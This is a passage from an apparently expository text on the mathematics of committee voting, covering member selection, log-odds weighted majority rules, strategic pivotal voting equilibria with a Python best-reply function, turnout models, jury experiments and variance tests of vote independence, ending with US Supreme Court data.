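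A single newcomer makes the committee even. If a coin breaks ties, it acts as a partner with competence 0.5 and odds of 1, so the newcomer's odds must exceed the ratio. For the best three members of the running committee, this requires a competence above 0.812, so being better than the committee's average is not enough. Feld and Grofman give the example of a committee with competences 0.5, 1 and 1, which is never wrong. Adding a member at 0.9, above the average of 0.83, lowers its accuracy to 0.975. They prove that, if nobody is worse than a coin, a newcomer who is more accurate than the committee's majority always helps. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the majority of the best three has an accuracy of 0.902 and a newcomer only needs to be above 0.812 to improve it.

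To choose the best committee from a pool of independent candidates, it is enough to compare the top K for each K. Replacing a member by a better one can never lower accuracy, because the slope of accuracy in p_i is a pivot probability, which cannot be negative. Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, state this as a lemma. Adding members in order of competence, one at a time, passes through all of these committees, so one run of the three-line program supplies every distribution that is needed. *Whom to Ask?* (2012), on selecting users of a micro-blog service to settle a question by vote, builds up the Poisson-binomial distribution of wrong votes in a similar way. For the running committee, with a coin for ties:

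| Members, best first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.902 | 0.850 | 0.850 |

Accuracy can fall and then rise again as less competent members are added, so stopping at the first decline can miss the best committee. Suppose one candidate has a competence of 0.9 and six have 0.7. Committees of the best one, three, five and seven candidates have accuracies of 0.900, 0.868, 0.890 and 0.911, so the full committee is the most accurate even though adding the first pair lowers accuracy. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) attributes two findings to Karotkin and Paroush (2003): this initial decline, and the possibility of an optimal size beyond which more voters lower accuracy.

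The claim that larger groups are more reliable still holds if the appointing body cannot tell candidates apart. If it fills each seat by an independent random draw from a large population, the number of correct votes is binomial, with the population's average competence as the success probability, by the averaging argument for separate draws. Condorcet's theorem then applies in full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as one way to defend large-scale democracy against the proposal that a few competent citizens should decide. The success of this defense depends on whether anyone can reliably identify the competent citizens.

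Competence may also depend on the committee's size, because time and money are limited. Arrhenius and Markström suppose that a fixed total time T is divided equally among the members, and that studying the issue for time t gives a member a competence of 1/2 + ct, up to a maximum of 1, where c is the member's learning rate. If everyone learns at the same rate, one person working for the whole time is more accurate than three people working for a third of it each, until T is long enough for all three to become infallible. Three people need to learn more than twice as fast as one to do better, even when T is short. Five people need to learn more than 8/3 times as fast, seven people more than 16/5 times, and a large committee of n people more than about √(πn/2) times.

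These factors are reciprocals of pivot probabilities. When competence is near one half, each member's pivot probability is about what it would be if everyone voted by coin flip, which is 0.5 for three members and 0.375 for five. The members' gains in competence add up to cT however many of them share the time, so the committee's accuracy rises by cT times the pivot probability, while a single person's accuracy rises by cT. In this model, a larger committee is worthwhile only if its members learn faster together than alone, for example by dividing up the investigation.

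### Weighting votes by competence

Dropping weak members is a crude way to use knowledge of competence, since it gives some members a full vote and others none. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush found the best rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, present the same theorem. If votes are independent and the two options are equally likely to be correct in advance, no rule is more accurate than a weighted majority with weights

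w_i = log(p_i/(1 − p_i))

The short proof in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) compares the probability of a given pattern of votes if yes is correct with its probability if no is correct. If yes is correct, the pattern has probability equal to the product of p_i over the yes voters and 1 − p_i over the no voters. If no is correct, p_i and 1 − p_i change places. The first probability divided by the second is the product of the yes voters' odds divided by the product of the no voters' odds. The better guess is therefore the side with the larger product, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums of weights. The argument applies to each pattern separately, so no other rule can do better on any pattern.

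In the running committee the odds are 9, 4, 2.333, 1.5 and 1. The 0.5 member has weight zero. The 0.9 member and any one of the middle three outweigh the other two, since even 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 exceeds 4 × 2.333 = 9.33. The middle three together outweigh the 0.9 member, because the product of their odds is 14. The best rule is therefore the one that gives the 0.9 member two votes, the next three one vote each and the last none, with three votes needed to win. It is the casting-vote committee from the discussion of pivot probabilities. Its accuracy is

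0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4) + 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.912

compared with 0.902 for a simple majority of the best three.

Shapley and Grofman's examples show larger gains. For competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the best member has an accuracy of 0.9, a simple majority 0.877 and the weighted rule 0.927. The weighted rule lets the two strong members decide when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they don't. With 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best rule is to follow the third member alone, since 1.22 × 1.5 is less than 2.33. If the first member improves to 0.65, simple majority becomes best. A member's weight depends only on that member's competence, but the influence it confers depends on everyone else's. (The weights printed in the paper are logarithms to base 10, although it labels them as natural logarithms. This makes no difference to the rule.)

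Simple majority is the best rule when the product of the odds of the q least competent members is larger than that of the other q − 1. The best three members of the example committee just meet this condition (9.33 against 9), but the full committee is far from meeting it (3.5 against 36).

A member who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the rule counts that member's vote for the opposite option. In the committee with competences 0.72, 0.72 and 0, the third member is always wrong, so a group that knew this could always be right by choosing the option that member votes against.

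The sum should also include what the group knows about the options before the vote. If yes is correct in 80% of such cases, the group should add log(0.8/0.2) to the yes side, as if another member with a competence of 0.8 always voted yes. The individual weights do not change. Shapley and Grofman describe the effect as a special majority requirement for the less likely option. *A general theorem and eight corollaries in search of correct decision*, by Nitzan and Paroush, extends the rule to the decision maker's preferences and biases, and shows when the best procedure is simple majority, a single expert, or a weighted or qualified majority.

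For large groups, Berend and Kontorovich bound the error of the best rule using what they call the committee potential, Λ = Σ(p_i − 1/2)w_i. The probability of a wrong decision is at most exp(−Λ/2), and it tends to zero if and only if Λ tends to infinity. For the running committee, Λ is 1.50 and the bound is 0.47, far above the true error of 0.088, so the bound is of little use for a small committee.

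The condition on Λ is weaker than the one for simple majority. When p_i = 1/2 + 0.1/√i, member i contributes about 0.04/i to Λ, and these contributions sum to infinity. The accuracy of the weighted majority therefore approaches 1 as the committee grows, whereas the accuracy of a simple majority never exceeds 0.655. The convergence is very slow, and with a million members the weighted majority's accuracy is about 0.78.

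### When competences must be learned

Calculating the weights requires each member's competence, which is usually estimated from past decisions. The weighted rule tolerates small errors in these estimates because many sets of weights produce the same winning coalitions. In the example committee, giving the top member two votes remains the best rule as long as that member's true competence is between 0.862 and 0.933. Below that range, the 0.8 and 0.7 members together should outvote the top member and the 0.6 member, and above it, the top member should decide alone.

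Weights estimated from short records can be badly wrong. Suppose member i has been right k_i times in m_i independent cases. Putting the observed rate k_i/m_i into the log-odds formula gives an infinite weight to anyone with a perfect record, even a record of one case. Berend and Kontorovich show that this plug-in rule is reliable when records are long enough to contain a fair number of both successes and mistakes. For short records they analyse the weight k_i/m_i − 1/2. This weight is always finite and is roughly proportional to the log-odds when competence is near one half, but it cannot take full advantage of a single outstanding expert.

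They also prove that no single rule is best for all possible competences when the records are the only information. A prior distribution for each competence removes the difficulty. Given independent priors, only the mean of each p_i matters for the next vote, as in the earlier averaging argument for separate draws. The best weight is therefore the log-odds of that mean. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, the mean after k_i successes in m_i cases is (k_i + 1)/(m_i + 2), and the weight is

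log[(k_i + 1)/(m_i − k_i + 1)]

A member with five successes in five cases gets odds of 6, and a member with 70 in 100 gets odds of 71/31, or about 2.29. The first member's odds are still higher, but that member can no longer outvote everyone else alone.

Liu and Etesami propose two methods for a group that learns while it votes. In each round, all the candidates answer a question, and the group then learns the correct answer and updates its estimates of their competences. They measure performance by regret, which is the total accuracy lost over all rounds compared with a group that knew the competences from the start.

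- The first looks for the best one-person-one-vote committee. It starts with everyone and keeps a confidence interval for each competence. When the intervals of two candidates no longer overlap, it tests whether the stronger candidates would gain from adding the weaker one, either alone or with those ranked below. If no such addition helps, it drops them all. Testing whole groups guards against the error of stopping at the first decline.
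- The second keeps everyone and adjusts the weights, using optimistic estimates of each competence so that it doesn't write off a candidate after a few unlucky rounds.

The first method's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but it is inversely proportional to the square of the smallest gap between two candidates' competences, because nearly equal candidates are hard to rank. The second method's regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds and does not depend on the gap.

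In a simulation with 20 experts, the best committee had nine members and an accuracy of 0.992. The first method reached 0.980 within 10,000 rounds, while a standard learning algorithm for choosing combinations reached 0.370. Liu and Etesami also used language models as the experts. With five models answering common-sense questions, the best committee had three members and an accuracy of 0.810, which the method matched. With nine models solving school mathematics problems, the weighted method reached the optimum of 0.927.

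For two options and known competences, the log-odds formula gives the weights directly. Liu and Etesami's questions can have several possible answers, so they solve an optimisation problem in each round instead, which becomes slow for large groups. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), on selecting language models to vote together, derives the log-odds weights for two options, also assuming independence. The top-K shortcut depends on independence too. If two strong candidates always give the same answer, the second adds no information, and a weaker candidate who makes different mistakes may be a better choice.

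## Voting as if your vote decides

The accuracy figures so far assume that every member votes for the option their own information favours. But a member who only wants a correct decision can have reason to vote the other way. Their vote changes the outcome only when they are pivotal, so they should vote for the option more likely to be correct in that case. The others must then have split in a particular way, which is evidence about what they know.

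Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, used this reasoning to challenge the usual reading of Condorcet's theorem. Each member of their committee wants the better of two options to win and has a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to one of them. They found that everyone voting by their own signal is not, in general, a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

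### The odds of guilt for a pivotal juror

Take a jury that convicts if at least q members vote guilty. Juror i is pivotal when exactly q − 1 of the others do. If the jurors' signals are independent once the defendant's guilt or innocence is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

odds of guilt = prior odds × signal odds × P(q − 1 guilty votes among the others | guilty) / P(q − 1 guilty votes among the others | innocent)

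The signal odds are p_i/(1 − p_i) after a guilty signal and (1 − p_i)/p_i after an innocent one. The last factor is a ratio of two Poisson-binomial probabilities, because each colleague's probability of voting guilty can depend on whether the defendant is guilty. A colleague who follows their signal votes guilty with probability p_j if the defendant is guilty and 1 − p_j if the defendant is innocent, while for a colleague who always votes guilty the probability is 1 in both cases.

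The juror should vote guilty if the odds of guilt exceed the harm of convicting an innocent person divided by the harm of acquitting a guilty one. If the two harms are equal, this threshold is 1.

Suppose the running committee is the jury, its five probabilities are the members' competences, the prior odds are even, and wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal are equally bad. Suppose also that the other four members follow their signals. Under unanimity, the 0.9 member is pivotal only if all four vote guilty. This has probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168 if the defendant is guilty and 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.012 if not, a ratio of 14. If the 0.9 member's own signal is innocent, it divides the odds by 9. The odds of guilt are then 14/9, or about 1.56, so the most competent member should vote guilty even with an innocent signal.

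The same calculation for every member and quota gives these odds of guilt after an innocent signal:

| Member | Quota 3 | Quota 4 | Quota 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.26 | 7.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 3.03 | 23.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 6.14 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10.9 | 126 |

Under simple majority, a juror is pivotal when the other four split two against two, which is equally likely whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The ratio is therefore 1, and everyone follows their signal (the 0.5 member, whose signal is worthless, is indifferent). With a quota of four, only the 0.9 member still follows their signal, because the weaker members have less reliable signals and better-informed colleagues.

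In *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) proved that this ordering holds for members of unequal competence under any quota. If following the signal is rational for one member, it is rational for every more competent member, so it is enough to check the least competent. They also proved that following signals is an equilibrium if the two states have the same prior probability, errors are equally bad in both, each member's accuracy is the same in both, and reversing every vote reverses the decision.

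Without that symmetry, a quota can elicit honest votes only if no other quota would do better when everyone votes honestly. Quotas of four and five fail this test for the running committee, because their accuracies with honest votes are 0.750 and 0.575, against 0.850 for simple majority. But choosing the best quota isn't always enough. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so that a guilty vote requires odds of guilt above 9. The odds are 2.57 after exactly three guilty signals and 17.4 after exactly four, so four is the right quota. The table shows that the first four members should then vote innocent after an innocent signal, but the 0.5 member, whose odds are 10.9, should still vote guilty whatever the signal.

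### When a tie is evidence

Simple majority loses its neutrality if signals are more reliable in one state than in the other. Suppose every juror's signal is right with probability 0.8 if the defendant is guilty and 0.7 if innocent. An even split is more likely when signals are less reliable, so a tie among the other jurors is evidence of innocence. Each pair of opposing votes multiplies the odds of guilt by (0.8 × 0.2)/(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.762, and a juror's own guilty signal multiplies them by 0.8/0.3 = 2.67. In a jury of seven, a tie among the other six and a guilty signal give odds of 2.67 × 0.762³ = 1.18, so the juror follows the signal. In a jury of nine, a tie among the other eight lowers the odds to 0.90, so the juror votes innocent. *Committee decisions* (Laslier and Weibull, 2006) describes the general problem, in which the evidence from a hypothetical tie outweighs any one member's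 information if the committee is large enough.

A voter can often tell which way the evidence points without knowing the others' strategies exactly. Evdokimov does this for voters who each receive a signal about whether conditions are "high" or "low" and are more inclined to vote yes after a high signal. He compares two groups of colleagues, where each member of the second is at least as likely to vote yes as the corresponding member of the first. If the first group's expected number of yes votes is at least q, the second group is less likely than the first to cast exactly q − 1.

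The proof raises one colleague's probability at a time. An increase of Δ changes the chance of exactly q − 1 yes votes by

Δ × [P(T = q − 2) − P(T = q − 1)]

where T is the total of everyone else in the group. By Darroch's theorem on the peak, T's distribution is still rising between q − 2 and q − 1, so the bracket is negative at every step. If even the more willing group is expected to cast at most q − 2 yes votes, the comparison reverses.

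For example, suppose a proposal needs three yes votes and you have four colleagues, who vote yes with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the low state. Each probability is 0.1 higher in the high state. Exactly two of them vote yes with probability 0.214 in the low state and 0.092 in the high state. Conditioning on being pivotal therefore multiplies the odds of the high state by 0.43. These colleagues would usually pass the proposal without your vote, so their failure to do so is evidence against it.

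Evdokimov uses these comparisons to show that pivotal reasoning does not prevent a committee with nearly perfect signals from matching its decision to the state. If an agenda-setter makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal that enough members would want only in the high state, the probability that it passes tends to 1 in the high state and to 0 in the low state as the signals become perfect. The committee's size stays fixed, whereas most results of this kind rely on a growing electorate.

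### Unanimous juries of equals

When all jurors are equally competent and unanimity is required, there is often no equilibrium in which they all follow their signals or all always vote guilty. If the others follow their signals, a juror should always vote guilty. If the others always vote guilty, the juror is certain to be pivotal and should follow the signal. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed the equilibrium in which jurors with an innocent signal vote guilty with some probability s between 0 and 1.

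For even prior odds and equal costs, s must leave such a juror indifferent:

[(1 − p)/p] × {[p + (1 − p)s] / [(1 − p) + ps]}^(n − 1) = 1

With p = 0.7 and twelve jurors, s is 0.82, and the jury convicts 52% of guilty defendants and 21% of innocent ones. If the jurors followed their signals, it would convict about one in seventy guilty defendants and one in two million innocent ones. Adding jurors does not help. As the jury grows, s rises towards 1 and the probability of convicting an innocent defendant tends to 0.23, whereas under simple majority the probabilities of both kinds of error tend to zero.

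### A better equilibrium under simple majority

The example committee can do better than honest voting even when honest voting is an equilibrium. If the 0.6 member always votes guilty and the 0.5 member always votes innocent, their votes cancel, the best three members decide by majority, and accuracy rises from 0.850 to 0.902.

Nobody gains by deviating from this arrangement. Each of the best three is pivotal when the other two disagree, which is equally likely in both states, so each follows their signal. The 0.6 member is pivotal when exactly two of the best three vote guilty. The ratio for this split is 4.33, as already found, which outweighs an innocent signal because that signal divides the odds by only 1.5. For the 0.5 member the ratio is the reciprocal, 0.23, so voting innocent is right whatever the signal.

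In a starker example from Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, one member is always right and the other two are better than chance but fallible. Accuracy falls if just one of the weaker members stops following their signal. But if both stop, and one always votes yes while the other always votes no, the expert decides and the committee never errs.

Andrew McLennan proved in 1998 that the best equilibrium of such a committee is as good as any set of strategies the members could adopt. Because the members share a goal, any member who gained by deviating from the best combination of strategies would improve the result for all of them. No improvement on the best combination is possible, so it is an equilibrium. For the running committee under simple majority, that combination is the one above, since no other assignment of strategies exceeds 0.902. The theorem restores much of Condorcet's conclusion for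 rational voters, because some equilibrium is at least as accurate as honest voting. It doesn't provide a way to find that equilibrium or ensure that the members settle on it.

A similar argument covers voting rules. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that if a rule is the best of all possible rules for honest voters, then honest voting is an equilibrium under it. If a voter could improve the committee's decisions by voting dishonestly, building that strategy into the rule would produce a better rule. With the optimal weights, which give the 0.9 member two votes and the 0.5 member none, the committee in the running example can therefore vote honestly and decide correctly with probability 0.912.

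Abstention achieves the 0.902 with less coordination, because neither weak member has to know how the other will vote. Suppose the majority of votes cast decides, a coin toss breaks ties, and the 0.5 member abstains. If the 0.6 member votes, that vote matters only when it opposes a two-to-one majority of the best three, turning a decision into a coin toss. Such a majority is far more reliable than the 0.6 member's signal, so the 0.6 member should abstain too. Feddersen and Pesendorfer named this the swing voter's curse. *Aggregating Information by Voting* considers citizens who differ in expertise when voting costs nothing. Many of them ignore their signals and abstain for the same reason, although each tentatively favours one side.

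### Finding equilibria by repeated best response

We can search for an equilibrium by starting with a strategy for each member, then replacing one member's strategy at a time with the best reply to the others until nobody wants to change. The function below uses `add` from the pivot-probability program. A strategy is a pair of votes, the first after a guilty signal and the second after an innocent one, with 1 for guilty, so following the signal is (1, 0). The number `bar` is the cost ratio divided by the prior odds.

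```
from math import isclose

def best_reply(i, votes, p, q, bar=1.0):
    G = H = [1.0]
    for j, (a, b) in enumerate(votes):
        if j != i:
            G = add(G, p[j] * a + (1 - p[j]) * b)
            H = add(H, (1 - p[j]) * a + p[j] * b)
    reply = []
    for s, old in zip((p[i], 1 - p[i]), votes[i]):
        guilty, innocent = G[q-1] * s, bar * H[q-1] * (1 - s)
        reply.append(old if isclose(guilty, innocent)
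                     else int(guilty > innocent))
    return reply
```

G is the distribution of the number of guilty votes among the other members if the defendant is guilty, and H is the distribution if the defendant is innocent. The code compares products instead of dividing to avoid a division by zero when a member is never pivotal. An indifferent member keeps their old vote.

Under unanimity, everyone on the example committee starts by following their signals, and members then revise their votes one at a time, least competent first. The 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 members switch in turn to always voting guilty, and accuracy rises from 0.575 to 0.650, 0.749, 0.850 and 0.900. The process stops there, with the 0.9 member deciding alone. With a quota of four, only the 0.5 and 0.6 members switch, and the other three decide by majority with an accuracy of 0.902.

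When members share a goal and revise their strategies one at a time, the process must stop, because every change raises accuracy and there are only 4^5 = 1,024 combinations of strategies. If members weigh errors differently, a change that helps one may hurt another, so the process is no longer guaranteed to stop.

Simultaneous revision can fail even when members share a goal. Under unanimity, all five members first switch to always voting guilty. Each then sees that the other four will certainly vote guilty, so the four members with useful signals go back to following them. In the next round they switch to guilty again, and accuracy alternates between 0.5 and 0.65 forever. With a quota of four, the 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 members all switch to guilty, which convicts every defendant. Each of them then reasons that their vote matters only if the 0.9 member has voted innocent, so all four switch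 to innocent. The committee now acquits every defendant, nobody is pivotal, and the process stops at an accuracy of 0.5.

That last outcome is a genuine equilibrium, and a useless one. Under simple majority the running committee has a range of equilibria:

- Everyone votes guilty regardless, with accuracy 0.5.
- Everyone follows their signal, with accuracy 0.850.
- The 0.7 and 0.5 members cancel each other, with accuracy 0.876.
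- The 0.6 and 0.5 members cancel each other, with accuracy 0.902.

The program stops at once if it starts from the second. But the 0.5 member loses nothing by always voting innocent, and after that change the 0.6 and 0.7 members would each gain by always voting guilty. The committee ends at 0.902 or 0.876, depending on which of them switches first. For a small committee, it is therefore safer to try many starting points, or all 1,024 combinations, and keep the most accurate result.

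### Procedures that encourage honest votes

Laslier and Weibull propose a slightly randomised majority rule to remove the useless equilibria. If one randomly drawn ballot decides the case, every vote matters whatever the others do, so honest voting is best. They prove that adding a small random element to majority rule makes honest voting the only equilibrium, and that a slight distaste for voting against one's own judgement has the same effect when the committee is large.

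Their members are all equally competent, and this matters. Suppose that in the running committee a random ballot decides with probability 0.1 and the majority vote decides with probability 0.9. The equilibrium in which everyone votes guilty disappears. The equilibrium in which the 0.6 and 0.5 members cancel each other survives, because the 0.6 member would gain 0.002 from the random ballot by following their signal but lose 0.047 from the majority vote. Its survival does no harm here, since it is better than honest voting.

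The more familiar remedy is to talk before voting. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, answered Feddersen and Pesendorfer by adding two features of real juries, communication and mistrials. If jurors have similar preferences and prior beliefs, they can reveal their signals honestly in a straw vote. They then all have the same information and agree on the verdict under any quota. The committee in the running example would reach 0.912 this way if it knew its members' competences. Laslier and Weibull add that jurors with extreme preferences may hide their signals in the straw vote, and that uninformative equilibria exist here too.

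Mistrials change when a juror is pivotal. Suppose that conviction and acquittal both need all five votes, that any split causes a mistrial, and that a mistrial is equally bad for guilty and innocent defendants. A juror is now pivotal when the other four agree on either verdict. After the 0.9 member gets an innocent signal, the other four are unanimous for acquittal with probability 0.152 and for conviction with probability 0.028. A guilty vote would mostly turn correct acquittals into mistrials, so the 0.9 member votes innocent. The others also vote innocent after an innocent signal, except the 0.5 member, who is indifferent. The jury reaches a verdict in only 15% of trials, but that verdict is right 99% of the time.

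### Effort and turnout

Pivot probabilities also measure the reward for becoming better informed. The pivot probability is the slope of majority accuracy in p_i, so if member i values a correct decision at V, raising p_i by d is worth V × d × pivot_i to them. Suppose each of the five members values a correct decision at £1,000, and the member with competence 0.5 could reach 0.6 by studying the case. Majority accuracy would rise by 0.0214, which is worth £21 to that member and £107 to the whole committee. If studying costs the member £50 in lost time, they won't do it, although the committee would gain.

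When one member studies, another member's study also becomes less useful. If the 0.5 member reaches 0.6, the 0.9 member's pivot probability falls from 0.320 to 0.294. In the equilibrium where the 0.6 and 0.5 members cancel each other, small improvements by either are worth nothing, because neither uses their signal. The 0.6 member's competence would have to exceed 0.812 before the signal was worth following. The incentive to study shrinks as the committee grows. When everyone has a competence of 0.6 and follows their signal, the pivot probability is 0.201 in a committee of eleven and 0.010 in a committee of 101.

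In the turnout model that Meir and Ghalme start from, a citizen votes if the pivot probability times the value of winning, plus any satisfaction from doing a civic duty, is at least the cost of voting. Subtracting that satisfaction from the cost and dividing by the value of winning gives the citizen's effective cost. In equilibrium, everyone whose effective cost is below some threshold votes, and the threshold equals the pivot probability at that turnout.

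Suppose N citizens are evenly divided between two candidates, effective costs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and a coin settles ties. If a fraction c votes, one more vote raises its candidate's chance by about half of √(2/(πcN)). Setting this equal to c gives

c = (1/(2πN))^(1/3)

which is 5.4% of an electorate of 1,000 and 0.54% of an electorate of a million. If 55% of the million prefer one candidate, the pivot probability falls exponentially with the number of votes cast, and only around 600 people vote. In the limit only citizens with no effective cost turn out, and the candidate with more of them wins, even if most of the population prefers the other.

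Real turnout is far higher. Meir and Ghalme explain it by letting voters misjudge their influence. If people feel pivotal whenever they expect a close race, however many are voting, there are equilibria with substantial turnout near the levels at which each candidate has the same number of supporters voting. The less popular candidate can then have a real chance of winning, however large the electorate. Meir and Ghalme cite a large field experiment by Gerber and colleagues (2020) in which people greatly overestimated the chance of a narrow margin. They also cite laboratory work by Levine and Palfrey (2007) in which abstention rose with the margin and the number of voters, as pivotal reasoning predicts.

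### What people do in experiments

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory of jury voting on groups of three and six, under majority and unanimity, with and without discussion beforehand. The subjects received signals that were right 70% of the time. For unanimity without discussion, the mixed equilibrium predicts that subjects with an innocent signal vote guilty 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. The subjects did so 36% and 48% of the time.

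The rise with group size is strong evidence of strategic voting, because people who ignored the voting rule would have no reason to vote differently in a larger group. But the rise is smaller than predicted, and this greatly affects verdicts because a six-person jury's probability of conviction is the sixth power of each juror's probability of voting guilty. If jurors with innocent signals vote guilty 65% of the time, the jury convicts an innocent defendant with probability 0.19, compared with 0.07 if they do so 48% of the time. In the experiment, wrongful convictions were less common under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction.

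These subjects knew exactly how reliable their signals were, but real jurors do not. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) withheld the probabilities and compared votes under majority and unanimity. Their subjects still voted strategically, much as in the earlier experiments. So people seem to grasp the direction of the inference even when they cannot calculate it. The exact equilibrium is a less reliable forecast, particularly for unanimous verdicts, where each juror's small departures from it multiply.

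## Checking the probabilities and the independence assumption

The calculations so far are exact only if the p_i are right and the votes are independent. A committee that keeps a record of its votes can check both.

### Estimating the probabilities

If member i voted yes in k_i of m_i recorded cases, the natural estimate of p_i is k_i/m_i, and its standard error is √(p_i(1 − p_i)/m_i). With 50 cases, the standard error is 0.042 for a member at 0.9 and 0.071 for a member at 0.5. Estimating a competence requires cases where somebody later established the right answer. For very short records, the estimate (k_i + 1)/(m_i + 2) used earlier for voting weights avoids probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

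Short records also make members look more different than they are. If everyone's true probability is 0.5 and each record has ten cases, the estimates will scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Then δ, the share of the binomial variance removed by differences between members, will appear to be about 0.1, though it is really 0. With records of m cases, chance alone produces an apparent δ of about 1/m.

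The recorded cases should also resemble the case being predicted. In *A Behavioural Power Index*, Kaniovski and Leech (2007) studied US Supreme Court votes, counting a vote for the party that brought the appeal as a yes. They kept only cases decided by the same nine justices and dropped those with several legal issues. Unanimous votes for the appealing party were more common than unanimous votes against it, which they attribute to the selection of cases. The justices' yes rates in this data therefore apply to cases the Court agreed to hear, not to appeals in general.

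A member may also vote differently when the vote matters. Clark, Montagnes and Spenkuch (2022), in *Politics from the Bench?*, found that a Supreme Court justice's ideology predicts their vote better when the justice is pivotal. So a p_i estimated from all cases may be wrong in close ones. This does not affect the justice's own pivot probability, but it makes the justice's vote depend on how the others split.

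### How errors in the inputs move a pivot probability

An error in p_j changes member i's pivot probability by the error times H, the difference P(T = q − 2) − P(T = q − 1), where T counts the yes votes of everyone except i and j. For the 0.5 and 0.9 members of the running committee, H is −0.264. If the 0.9 member's true value is 0.95, the 0.5 member's pivot probability is therefore 0.013 lower than calculated. The figures for all four colleagues of the 0.5 member are:

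| Colleague | H | Effect of a 0.05 increase | Standard error of p_j, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.264 | −0.013 | 0.042 |
| 0.8 | −0.302 | −0.015 | 0.057 |
| 0.7 | −0.328 | −0.016 | 0.065 |
| 0.6 | −0.306 | −0.015 | 0.069 |

If the four estimation errors are independent, their effects combine as the square root of the sum of squares. With records of 50 cases, the 0.5 member's estimated pivot probability is 0.214, with a standard error of 0.036. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 660 cases.

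The earlier averaging argument for separate draws shows that independent errors in the estimated probabilities cancel on average if they have mean zero, but errors that all members share do not. If all four colleagues' probabilities are 0.05 higher than estimated, the member with probability 0.5 has a pivot probability of 0.153, and if they are 0.05 lower, that pivot probability is 0.271.

The contrast between independent and shared errors is greater in a large body. Suppose 100 other members each vote yes with probability 0.55, so the pivot probability, that of exactly 50 yes votes, is 0.048. Independent errors of about 0.05 per member shift the expected total by about half a vote and change the pivot probability by around 10%. A shared error of 0.05 shifts the expected total by five votes and changes the pivot probability to 0.080 or 0.010, depending on the direction of the error. Shared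 errors arise when, for example, the record comes from a year of uncontroversial motions, and more cases from the same year won't remove them. It is better to repeat the calculation with all the p_i moved up and down together and average the results, as with an unknown common probability.

### Testing independence with the vote totals

The variance of the vote total is the sum of the members' own variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs:

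Var(S) = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) + 2 Σ over pairs of Cov(i, j)

Under independence the second sum is zero. The test is to divide the variance of the vote totals across recorded cases by Σ p_i(1 − p_i), which is 0.95 for the example committee.

Ecologists use this ratio to test whether species tend to live together. Each species corresponds to a member, each site to a case, and a species' presence at a site to a yes vote. Schluter (1984) proposed the test in *A Variance Test for Detecting Species Associations, with Some Example Applications*. *The Co-Occurrence of Species and the Co-Diversity of Sites* explains that the average covariance is positive when the ratio is above 1 and negative when it is below 1. To judge whether the difference from 1 could be due to chance, ecologists multiply the ratio by the number of cases N and compare the result with a chi-square distribution with N degrees of freedom.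 *Effects of grazing on plant functional groups across spatial scales* writes out these steps for a desert steppe.

The variance test can detect correlations too small to notice in any single pair. Suppose 100 members each vote yes half the time and every two votes have correlation 0.01. The variance of the total is 25 × (1 + 99 × 0.01) = 49.75, about double the 25 expected under independence. If the totals still follow a bell curve, the chance of a tie falls from 0.080 to about 0.057. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.01 from zero in one pair would take around 40,000 cases, but the test detects the dependence about 85% of the time with only 30.

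The chi-square comparison is rough for a small committee, whose totals take only a few values. A more reliable method is to repeatedly shuffle each member's votes across the cases, separately from the other members' votes, and recompute the variance each time. Shuffling preserves each member's yes rate and removes any connection between members' votes.

The variance ratio can also miss strong dependence, because positive and negative covariances can cancel. Suppose a committee of nine consists of a bloc of six that votes yes half the time and a bloc of three that always opposes it. The number of yes votes is always six or three, so its variance is 2.25. Σ p_i(1 − p_i) is also 2.25, so the ratio is 1. Yet nobody is pivotal under simple majority, while nine independent members who each vote yes with probability 0.5 would each be pivotal with probability 0.273.

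Two further checks catch such cases. The first applies Fisher's exact test to each pair of members. It sorts the cases by how the two voted and calculates how likely agreement or disagreement this strong would be by chance. A committee of nine has 36 pairs, so one or two will fail at the 5% level even if everyone votes independently. The second counts the cases in which a member's colleagues cast exactly q − 1 yes votes and compares the frequency with the calculated pivot probability. This check needs no model of dependence, but it needs a long record if the probability is small.

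### Nine justices

Kaniovski and Leech applied these ideas to three groups of nine justices, named after the chief justices of their time.

| | Warren | Burger | Rehnquist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 416 | 1,110 | 683 |
| Average yes probability | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Average correlation | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Equivalent independent voters | 1.48 | 2.21 | 1.79 |
| Range of individual power | 0.009–0.063 | 0.059–0.106 | 0.070–0.142 |

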